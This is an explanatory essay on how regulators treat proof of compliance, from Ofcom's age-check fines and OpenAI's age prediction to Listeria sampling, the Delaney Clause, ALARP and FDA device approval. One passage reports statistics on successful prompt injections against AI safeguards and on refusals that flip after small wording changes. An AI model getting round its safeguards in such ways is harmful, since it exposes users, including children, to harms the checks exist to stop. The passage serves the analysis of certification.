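# Certainty or risk-based assurance: what regulators require as proof of AI behaviour

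## What it means to prove that a system complies

Laws on online safety and artificial intelligence place duties on the companies that build and run computer systems, which can include keeping children away from pornography or keeping a medical program's errors within limits. Before a regulator can enforce such a duty, it has to decide whether the company has met it, which requires evidence of how the system behaves. That evidence is nearly always incomplete. Some rules still demand certainty, while others accept risk-based assurance, meaning justified confidence that a risk is low enough for the context, without a claim that it is zero.

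A regulator may want a yes or no on whether an AI system complies when the company can only report an error rate. OpenAI would have faced this problem with "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic material for adults, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. OpenAI could not have guaranteed that the mode kept children out, because it does not know for sure how old its users are. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a separate model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the hours when it is active and the user's stated age. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the software classed minors as adults 12% of the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors,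 & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10%, but that is a share of all users, so it would also count adults classed as minors. OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026.

Officials already ask chatbot companies questions of this kind. In January 2026 Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, began investigating whether Novi Ltd had broken the rules on age checks with an AI companion chatbot. The case grew out of a programme that, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), started with commercial pornography sites and later expanded to services where users post the material. In the United States, Senator Bill Cassidy (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had any tools to verify people's ages before they could use ChatGPT. A company can truthfully answer yes or no, but officials would learn very little from the answer about how many children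 get through. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, instead asked chatbot companies how they measure and test for harm and how they monitor and enforce their age restrictions. A developer can answer those questions in full even if it has only error rates to report.

### Yes-or-no decisions and yes-or-no facts

An age check tries to establish whether a user is under 18. That yes-or-no fact is the check's ground truth. The regulator's decision whether to fine a company is also yes-or-no, but there is usually no yes-or-no fact to base it on, because how well an age check works is a matter of degree. The regulator therefore sets a threshold and decides whether the company meets it.

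Section 81 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a company that publishes pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining "whether or not a particular user is a child". The checks must answer a yes-or-no question, but their effectiveness is a matter of degree. AVS Group, which provides adult sites, had what it called age verification. Ofcom judged that it was not highly effective and fined the company £1 million, with a further £1,000 a day if it did not put better checks in place within 72 hours. The company owed the full fine even though its old checks may well have stopped some children.

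Some of the evidence for such a decision can be indirect. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) concerns First Time Videos, a US company with two pornographic websites. Ofcom's staff saw explicit material on both sites in December 2024 and again in June 2025. By August 2025 the company had put a payment page in front of it. The staff did not go past that page, for legal and ethical reasons, but inferred from its wording that the sites still contained pornography. They relied on estimates from Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, to show that the sites had enough British visitors for the law to apply. The estimates ranged from about 1,700 to 17,700 visitors a month per site. The finding did not depend on showing that any particular child had got in. Ofcom's inferences are reasonable but are not direct proof, and the resulting fine of £80,000 is still definite.

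Courts also have to reach definite findings from uncertain evidence. A jury can retain some doubt, but its verdict is guilty or not guilty. In *In re B*, a child-protection case of 2008, Lord Hoffmann used ones and zeros to explain that a court must treat a disputed fact as either having happened or not, and that if doubt remains, the side with the burden of proof loses. An acquittal therefore does not establish innocence, just as a regulator's failure to act does not establish compliance. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* lists several reasons for closing an investigation, including insufficient evidence and the need to put staff on more urgent work. A company whose case is closed for either of these reasons cannot fairly claim that Ofcom found its system safe.

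### The six parts of a compliance demand

When people disagree about whether regulators should require "proof", they often have different parts of the demand in mind. There are six:

- the duty, which is what the company must do or bring about;
- the tolerated level of failure;
- the evidence that the regulator will accept;
- the confidence that this evidence must produce, which lawyers call the standard of proof;
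- the burden of proof, which is the job of producing the evidence and falls on the company or the regulator;
- the consequence if the company falls short.

A lawmaker could demand certainty in any of these parts. For each one, the table compares the demand that First Time Videos faced with an absolute version.

| Part | What First Time Videos faced | An absolute version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Use age checks so that children are "not normally able" to encounter the company's pornography | No child ever encounters it |
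| Tolerated failure | Checks must be "highly effective"; section 81 contains no percentage | No child ever passes as an adult |
| Evidence accepted | A suitable method that is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair | Proof that covers every possible user and situation |
| Confidence required | Ofcom must be "satisfied" that the company failed | No doubt of any kind |
| Burden of proof | The company must be able to demonstrate that its checks work; Ofcom must establish the breach | The company must rule out every conceivable failure |
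| Consequence | £80,000, plus £100 a day for up to 100 days if the breach continued | An automatic penalty for each failure, whatever care the company took |

In this case, the answer differed from part to part. The duty ("not normally") and the standard of effectiveness both leave room for failure, but Ofcom was categorical about evidence. It does not accept a user's own declaration of age or a payment method open to people under 18. First Time Videos had relied on a button marked "enter" and then, by August 2025, on a payment page that accepted debit cards, which children can hold. That was enough to settle the case, so Ofcom never had to measure how many children got past the payment page or say what number would have been acceptable.

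According to Ofcom's guidance, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, providers should have tested a method against "appropriate metrics", with results showing that it can correctly establish whether a user is a child. Whether the results are good enough depends on how much failure is tolerated. If OpenAI's software did let through 12% of minors, more testing would make that figure more precise, but it could not establish whether 12% is too high.

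Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, base a proposal for certifying AI on this separation. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. In the second, engineers estimate the system's failure rate and compare it with that number. The model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl find no such number in the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They object that current practice mixes a value judgement about how much harm to accept with an engineering assessment of how much harm there is. The objection seems right, but the number may be missing because publishing one is politically difficult. An authority that tolerates a 1% failure rate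 in age checks, for example, would be publicly accepting that one child in a hundred may get through.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. First Time Videos had a duty to keep a written record of its age checks and publish a summary. Ofcom could not find any record on the sites and concluded that the company had broken the duty. After the provisional decision, the company's lawyer asked for a meeting, but the company never made any representations about the findings. Ofcom's guidance does not oblige a company to make representations, but if it makes none, the regulator goes on to a decision with the evidence it has.

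### Legal standards of proof

Courts in the English-speaking world mostly use three standards of proof. Civil courts ordinarily decide on the balance of probabilities, which US courts call the preponderance of the evidence. Under this standard, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. For some more serious civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital, US courts require clear and convincing evidence, which means the claim must be highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities translates easily into a number, just over 50%. Even the criminal standard does not require certainty, because courts would then convict hardly anyone.

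Regulators often use vaguer terms. Ofcom can issue a provisional notice once it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that a company has broken a duty. For a final decision it must be "satisfied" of the breach, and an official who took no part in the investigation makes that decision. The distinction can blur in practice. In the final decision against First Time Videos, Ofcom still introduced some of its findings with "reasonable grounds to believe". Penalties can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

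These standards govern how sure a court or regulator must be about a claim; they are not engineering targets. The claim itself has to come from the duty and the tolerated level of failure. Suppose a rule allows an age check to let through at most 5% of children and, after testing, there is a 60% probability that the true rate is within that limit. A developer who has to prove compliance on the balance of probabilities succeeds, because 60% is more than half. The same developer would fail under the clear and convincing standard, even though the 5% limit is unchanged. A regulator who had to prove a breach to that higher standard would also fail, because the probability of a breach is only 40%, so the outcome would depend entirely on who had the burden of proof.

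The "balance of probabilities" standard therefore does not permit a check that is right only 51% of the time. Conversely, a company might prove beyond reasonable doubt that its software lets through no more than 12% of children, but the check would still be rather weak.

### Why the behaviour of AI systems is hard to certify

An engineer can certify a bridge by measuring the steel and calculating the load. There are several obstacles to certifying an AI system in a comparable way, and they require different remedies.

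An AI system can give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it may refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next. One good answer is therefore only evidence of how often the model answers well.

The possible inputs are also unlimited, and small differences between them matter. Levy and Perl cite experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor format changes that didn't alter the meaning. A developer who has tested one wording therefore cannot be sure that the model will respond the same way to a similar one. It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it is still difficult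 to specify the desired behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across the full range of real uses.

Some users try to make the system fail. Bengio and colleagues describe a public contest that produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. Developers' reported figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show the attack success rate falling over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Newer models may do better, but certification would still be difficult because a failure rate depends on who is trying to cause failures and how often they try. Levy and Perl propose statistical tools that treat failures as random events, as aviation does, and leave deliberate attacks out of the certificate. That is a serious omission for an age check, since a curious fifteen-year-old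 has good reason to look for a way around it.

Developers also keep changing their products. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported results from more than 4,000 prompts, which its testers had tried before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new version. The institute, which is not a regulator, gave an overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk". A certificate issued before the launch would have described a version that teenagers no longer used.

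Finally, the developer may have no way to observe the fact that matters, such as a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a prediction can change over time, and an account that had the adult experience may move into the version for teenagers. When that happens, at least one of the two predictions was wrong. OpenAI will hear about some of its errors, because an adult misclassified as a child can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service, but a child misclassified as an adult has no reason to complain. The errors that a regulator cares about most are therefore the least likely to reach the company's records. Regulators have the same problem. When Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* raised serious doubts in 2026 about some systems that infer age from behaviour, it could say only that they "may have failed" to identify large numbers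 of children.

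## Rules that are worded as absolutes

Some rules are worded to allow no failures, even where a company cannot observe all of its failures. For example, the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to set limits on toxic substances that assure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". California's chatbot bill AB 1064, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Zero-tolerance rules, which are common in food law, treat any detectable amount of a substance as a breach.

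Lawmakers have sometimes chosen absolute wording on purpose, and a US appeals court has enforced it literally against a regulator that wanted to tolerate a negligible risk. When a rule actually allows no failures, a company cannot defend itself by showing that its failure rate is low.

### Why lawmakers choose absolute wording

One reason to word a rule as an absolute is that the harm is severe and nobody knows a safe dose. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives that cause cancer. According to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals ruling on the clause, scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for carcinogens and that it should therefore prohibit all of them.

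Absolute wording also makes it harder for exceptions to spread. James Delaney, the congressman behind the clause, was reacting to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He said the decision had opened the door to carcinogens "even if only a little", and he wanted the door "slammed shut and locked". A ban gives companies less to argue about than a numerical limit, since they can argue for years about whether a limit should be two parts per million or three.

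Finally, a zero limit is easy to enforce. Hanekamp and Wijnands, who criticise zero tolerance for residues of banned veterinary drugs, explain that under such a policy detecting any amount counts as both a health risk and a sign of illegal use. An inspector with a positive test does not need to estimate how much of the drug people ate or how many of them it will harm. The drawback is that the limit then depends on how sensitive the laboratory's test is. If chemists develop a more sensitive one, food that passed last year can fail this year, although neither the food nor the law has changed.

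### Zero tolerance for Listeria

*Listeria monocytogenes* is a bacterium that causes listeriosis, which has a high fatality rate. EU Regulation 2073/2005 sets limits for it in ready-to-eat food, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* tightens one of them from 1 July 2026. The European Commission was responding to a 15.9% rise in human cases between 2021 and 2022.

The limit covers ready-to-eat foods in which Listeria can grow, except those for infants and for special medical purposes. A tested batch fails if the laboratory detects the bacterium in 25 grams of any of five samples. Until July 2026 the limit applied only before the food left the producer's immediate control, but it now applies for as long as the food is on the market during its shelf-life.

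A rule that allows no positives does not guarantee clean food. Suppose the batch is made up of a large number of 25-gram portions, and let p be the share that contain the bacterium. If the tester picks portions at random and the laboratory never misses a contaminated one, each sample tests clean with probability 1 − p, and the batch passes when all five do, which has probability (1 − p)^5. The EU requires ten samples for infant food, so the exponent there is 10.

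| Share of portions contaminated | Chance of passing with five samples | Chance of passing with ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 45% | 5% | 0.3% |

A one-tonne batch contains 40,000 portions. If 2,000 of them (5%) are contaminated, the batch still passes the five-sample test about three times in four. The test catches a bad batch 95% of the time only if about 45% of the portions are contaminated. Catching a batch with 5% contamination that reliably would take 59 samples, and one with 1% contamination would take 299. Testing every portion would show whether any were contaminated, but the test uses up the food, so none could be sold.

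These figures overstate how well the test works. Laboratories miss some contaminated samples, and if the laboratory caught only 90% of them, the pass rate at 5% contamination would rise from 77% to 79%. Samples from the same corner of a pallet are also likely to be similar, so testing five of them can reveal less than testing five random ones.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose a regulator tested an age check on five randomly chosen children and failed it if any child was accepted as an adult. A check that wrongly accepts 12% of minors, the figure reported for OpenAI's age prediction, would pass 53% of the time.

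Researchers quoted in Food Safety News' *Researchers say zero risk not possible in food safety* (2021) warn that a company may never have found a pathogen in its product because it took too few samples, or because the pathogen has not arrived yet. The legal text has become more careful. Under the old notes on interpreting results, a batch was satisfactory if all the values indicated "the absence of the bacterium". The 2024 amendment changed this to "not detected in any of the sample units", which is all a laboratory can truthfully report.

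The EU also expects evidence beyond product samples. According to *What is Listeria monocytogenes*, a guide from Ireland's food regulator, the FSAI, producers must, where appropriate, run shelf-life studies to find out whether the bacterium can grow in their food, and take samples from processing areas and equipment. A regulator can learn more from this evidence than from the five product samples, because a contaminated slicing machine can contaminate every batch that passes through it.

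If a producer convinces the authority that Listeria will not exceed 100 colony-forming units per gram (roughly, 100 live bacteria) at any time during the shelf-life, the limit for that producer becomes 100 per gram in each of the five samples, instead of "not detected". The amendment kept this option (Food Manufacture, *Misinformation circulates around new EU Listeria rules*, 2026). Zero tolerance is therefore the default for producers who cannot make their case. The producer bears the burden of proof, but only has to prove the case "to the satisfaction of the competent authority", which is far from certainty.

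The Commission justifies the higher limit by saying that, for most consumers, only concentrations above 100 per gram are potentially harmful. It also considers that infants and people with weakened immune systems should not be exposed to the bacterium at any concentration. But people with weakened immune systems also eat ordinary ready-to-eat food, so the higher limit accepts some risk to them.

### The Delaney Clause

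The Listeria rule combines a strict limit with a modest test. The Delaney Clause was stricter because it barred approval of any additive the government had found to cause cancer in people or animals, even if the dose was tiny or the benefits were large.

The Delaney Clause applied to carcinogenic pesticide residues in some processed foods but not in raw crops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set a permitted level of residue for a raw crop even if the pesticide was a carcinogen. Food processed from the crop could also contain the residue, as long as the concentration stayed within the raw crop's limit. If drying or milling raised it above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the clause applied. A grower could therefore legally treat grapes with a pesticide whose residue made the raisins illegal.

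In 1988 EPA tried to soften the rule. It had found that four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) caused cancer, but it left their permits for processed food in place because it considered the risk *de minimis*, or too small to regulate. EPA had a sensible argument that the clause could remove one pesticide while leaving a more dangerous one in food. A 1987 study by the National Academy of Sciences had suggested that whether a pesticide becomes concentrated during processing may have little to do with how dangerous it is.

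The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that Congress had meant to ban all carcinogenic additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved" and that any change to the system would have to come from Congress. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. An EPA spokesman said that the agency did not have "much option" but to revoke the permits. In *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet* (1994), EPA turned down requests to put the revocations on hold. The ruling could also affect raw crops. According to government auditors at the GAO, another EPA policy required the agency to cancel a pesticide's permit for a raw crop if the pesticide could not get one for the processed version.

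The Delaney Clause is about as close as a regulator comes to demanding certainty, but it banned only additives that someone had found to cause cancer, in tests that scientists considered appropriate. Before 1988 the same four pesticides had been legal in processed food because there was no evidence against them, although they were presumably just as carcinogenic then. A textbook quoted by the court explains that the clause left room for scientific judgement about whether an additive met the conditions for a ban, but allowed no flexibility after that. Animal tests can miss a weak carcinogen, much as five samples can miss a contaminated portion of cheese, so the clause could not guarantee that food was free of unknown carcinogens.

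In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required EPA to find a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm in raw or processed food. An earlier bill by Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman would have replaced the zero-risk standard with a risk of one in a million. EPA could comply with the old rule by revoking permits, so the stronger objection was that the rule singled out the wrong pesticides, rather than that it was impossible to follow.

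The clause still applies to other food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw permission for the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

### The Benzene case

Twelve years before *Les v. Reilly*, the US Supreme Court refused to read a different safety law as a demand for zero risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had very little evidence of harm at 10 or below, so it relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to presume that no level was safe without clear proof and to set the limit as low as was feasible. Employers would have had to prove that a safe level existed, which OSHA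 itself thought impossible.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit of 1 part per million for workplace exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since driving a car carries some risk and few people would call it unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not presented a *significant* risk, and it had not tried to.

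Stevens did not say exactly what makes a risk significant, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, so an agency has wide discretion over where to draw the line. Stevens added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could err on the side of overprotection if reputable science supported it.

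The case is a weaker authority against zero risk than its most famous line suggests, partly because no majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed on the reasoning. Only four of the nine justices signed the part about "risk-free", and only three signed the part with the two examples. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit for a different reason, that Congress had given the government too little guidance. The other four justices dissented.

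Stevens was also interpreting a single statute. He accepted that OSHA's approach would have been proper if Congress had wanted to eliminate every risk of serious harm "completely and with absolute certainty", so his reasoning allows for laws like the Delaney Clause. The requirement of a significant risk can also allow a limit of zero. Congress had discussed a chemical so toxic that any exposure was likely to cause bladder cancer, and a ban on such a chemical would presumably have passed Stevens's test.

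The U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Court decided that OSHA did not. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can therefore demand very strict protection, as long as the protection is feasible.

### The Pfizer case

A European court rejected zero risk as a standard and, in the same judgment, upheld a complete ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic, virginiamycin, to make animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Nobody had proved that the danger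 was real, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. It argued that the authorities had applied a "zero-risk test" that no product could pass, because nobody can prove conclusively that a chemical poses no risk to public health now or in the future. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. The Council agreed that it could not withdraw a product on the basis of a zero-risk test, but denied that it had done so.

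In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the judges agreed with Pfizer that zero risk cannot exist in this field and that the authorities may not make it their goal or act on a purely hypothetical risk. But the authorities can act without conclusive proof of danger if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of a risk. Pfizer lost because the judges found that the Council had enough evidence, including a study on live rats, to act before the harm occurred.

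The judges divided the assessment of risk into two tasks: political authorities decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and scientists assess how likely and how serious the harm is. The authorities may depart from their own committee's advice, but they must then give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, approves of the judges' division, arguing that scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. Levy and Perl's proposal for certifying AI uses much the same division.

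The ruling is narrow. The judges were reviewing a decision by public authorities, and they left those authorities wide discretion. In the companion case, *Alpharma v Council*, they said they would intervene only if the authorities had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. EU law does not have to aim for the highest level of protection that is technically possible, but neither judgment prevents a regulator from choosing a very high one. Later cases give companies some further help because, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, authorities cannot require proof that there is no risk at all before lifting a precautionary measure.

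A company cannot use Benzene or Pfizer as an excuse for breaking a valid rule, because both cases were about how much evidence a public authority needs before it restricts a product. A cheesemaker with a positive Listeria sample cannot defend itself by saying that zero risk does not exist. Lawmakers can also reverse the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances by requiring anyone who wanted to use them to show that the substances were safe.

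### Which absolutes are real

A company can be certain that it complies with an absolute ban when the ban covers something it can stop doing. A sweet manufacturer can leave out Red No. 3, and OpenAI can be sure that no child is using ChatGPT's adult mode because it never launched that mode. But a company that keeps selling a product cannot be certain what the product will do. A cheesemaker cannot be sure that every portion is free of Listeria, and a chatbot developer cannot be sure that the chatbot will never encourage a teenager to harm themselves.

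A rule can still forbid such outcomes absolutely. If an inspector finds Listeria in a product to which the "not detected" limit applies, the batch fails, however many clean samples the producer has on file. Lawmakers can go further and impose strict liability, which makes a company responsible for an outcome however much care it took. In both cases the duty is absolute, but the company can offer only statistical evidence in advance. When a legislator says that a system must never fail, a developer should treat any failure as a breach, but should not promise that tests will prove the system can never fail.

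Requiring absolute evidence is different from wording a rule as an absolute. A regulator who insisted on proof that no child will ever get past an age check would in effect be banning the service, since closing it is the only sure way to comply. Some services may deserve to be banned, but the legislature should do that openly. If the legislature wants the service to continue, the regulator should publish both the limit and what its test is likely to miss. For example, the public would read "not detected in 25 g" differently if the label added that a batch with 5% contamination passes the test three times out of four.

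## Rules that ask for reasonable or tolerable risk

Many safety laws require a company to show only that it has taken every reasonable precaution, which it can do without promising zero failures. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". US regulators approve medical devices and license nuclear reactors on "reasonable assurance" that they are safe. Auditors use the same phrase for a certain grade of opinion, and US banks need a "reasonable belief" that they know who their customers are. Each of these standards leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, but they differ a good deal in how much they leave and in what a company has to show.

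### The British duty

The leading case on "reasonably practicable" began when a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed Mr Edwards, who was walking along it. According to the Barbados government's *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of slides on safety case law, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. His widow sued, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1949.

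The Coal Mines Act 1911 started from an absolute duty on the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this disproportion.

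Under this test, a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory. The burden of proof is also on the owner, and the 1974 Act kept it there even for criminal cases. Once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, even if nobody was hurt, section 40 requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies the same duty to nuclear sites, counts a possibility of harm as a risk if it is reasonably foreseeable. It also disregards whether a company, even a small one, can afford a precaution.

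The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls the target ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what this means, so inspectors have had to develop their own method, which HSE describes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Inspectors first compare the company's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. This comparison is usually enough. A company may use other measures if it shows that they control the risk at least as well.

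If the activity is complex or the technology is new, there may be little good practice. The company then follows whatever good practice exists and considers what more it could do. HSE presumes that it will take each further measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Common sense is often enough to decide. For example, £1 million is obviously too much to spend on sparing five workers bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. For less obvious cases, mostly in high-hazard industries, the company may need a cost-benefit analysis that puts a monetary value on the reduction in risk.

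HSE says that ALARP "does not represent zero risk" and that people will sometimes be harmed even when a company has done everything the law requires. An accident therefore does not prove that the company broke the law, although the company may then have to prove its defence in court.

### The bands of tolerability

HSE considers how large a risk is to begin with, as well as the cost of reducing it. Otherwise an employer could justify exposing someone to a terrible danger whenever removing it was expensive enough. HSE published the first version of its tolerability framework in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his report on the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry. The framework divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of dying in a given year.

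| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity should stop or change, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Regulators will not usually press for more |

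The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. Both limits are still high. A firm with 1,000 workers at the edge of the unacceptable band would expect one of them to die every year. By HSE's figures, the risk of a fatal accident for a worker in Great Britain is below 1 in 100,000 a year, so an employer's risk could be a hundred times the average and still be within the tolerable band. In most workplaces, the duty to reduce risk further therefore protects workers far more than the upper limit does.

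Individual risk also doesn't measure how many people a single accident could kill. A chemical plant may add very little to each neighbour's chance of dying this year and still be capable of killing fifty of them in one accident. Under a separate HSE criterion, the chance of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

None of these numbers is a legal limit. HSE says it uses the framework to inform its own decisions, not as guidance for companies. The legal duty continues even below one in a million, so a company should still take a very cheap precaution that would reduce a tiny risk further. A developer who applied these bands to an AI system could not claim to have complied with British law just because the estimated risk was below one in a million.

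### A worked example

Suppose 50 people work at a plant where each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of dying in an explosion. This is in the tolerable band, so the operator has to consider further precautions. A new shutdown system would halve the risk to 1 in 20,000, would last for 20 years and would cost £400,000. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

50 × 20 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.05.

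To compare this with the cost, the operator needs a value for preventing one death. At £2 million, which is about what the UK Treasury uses, the benefit is £100,000. A real analysis would add injuries and damage to the plant, and would discount future years. The system costs four times as much as it is worth, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

Under ALARP, the operator must install the system even though it costs four times its benefit, unless that cost is *grossly* disproportionate. If C is the cost, B the benefit and F the disproportion factor, the operator may refuse only when C is greater than F × B. With a benefit of £100,000 and an invented factor of 6, the operator has to spend up to £600,000, so it must buy the £400,000 system.

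The outcome depends largely on the factor, which neither the 1974 Act nor the courts have fixed. At the inquiry into Sizewell B, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, which would excuse this operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned report, describes current practice in the nuclear industry as a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable band, falling to 1 at the bottom. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE gives no formula but explains that a larger initial risk justifies a larger disproportion.

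The answer also depends on how accurately the engineers estimate the risk. If they overestimated both probabilities by a factor of two, the benefit falls to £50,000 and the system costs eight times that. With a disproportion factor of 6, the operator no longer has to buy it. Few engineers could estimate the chance of a rare explosion to within a factor of two, so the calculation is convincing only when the result is far from the threshold. HSE treats the calculation as one consideration among several.

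The requirement that the disproportion be gross is itself unsettled. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety practitioners' magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. The Taskforce reports that people disagree about whether Lord Mance's comment is binding.

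The Taskforce wanted new legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised a narrower change, a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry, which ministers intended to finalise by the end of 2026. They also promised that an expert panel would define the bands for nuclear risks by June, without changing HSE's framework itself. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. After decades of working with the phrase "reasonably practicable", British companies still cannot be sure how far their spending on safety must exceed its benefit.

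### "Reasonable assurance" in devices, reactors and audits

In practice, the meaning of "reasonable assurance" depends on who uses it, though the phrase looks like a standard of proof somewhere between a hunch and certainty.

Under the FDA's *§ 860.7* (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe when the "probable benefits to health" from its intended use outweigh any probable risks. The evidence must also show that there is no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A dangerous device can pass this test if the disease is worse. Suppose an implant kills 1 patient in 200, but without it 20 of those 200 would die within a year. The FDA could reasonably approve it, even though a 1 in 200 chance of death is five times HSE's upper limit for a year's work. To count as effective, a device must produce clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population",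 but it does not have to work for everyone.

The FDA is stricter about evidence. A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence", meaning evidence from which qualified experts can fairly conclude that the device is safe and effective. This ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on the market. To show effectiveness, the manufacturer normally needs well-controlled investigations, with a written plan, a suitable comparison group and steps to minimise bias. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count, though the FDA may still use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable, which is sensible because even one injury is a reason to investigate. The manufacturer must produce the evidence, and the agency decides whether it is enough.

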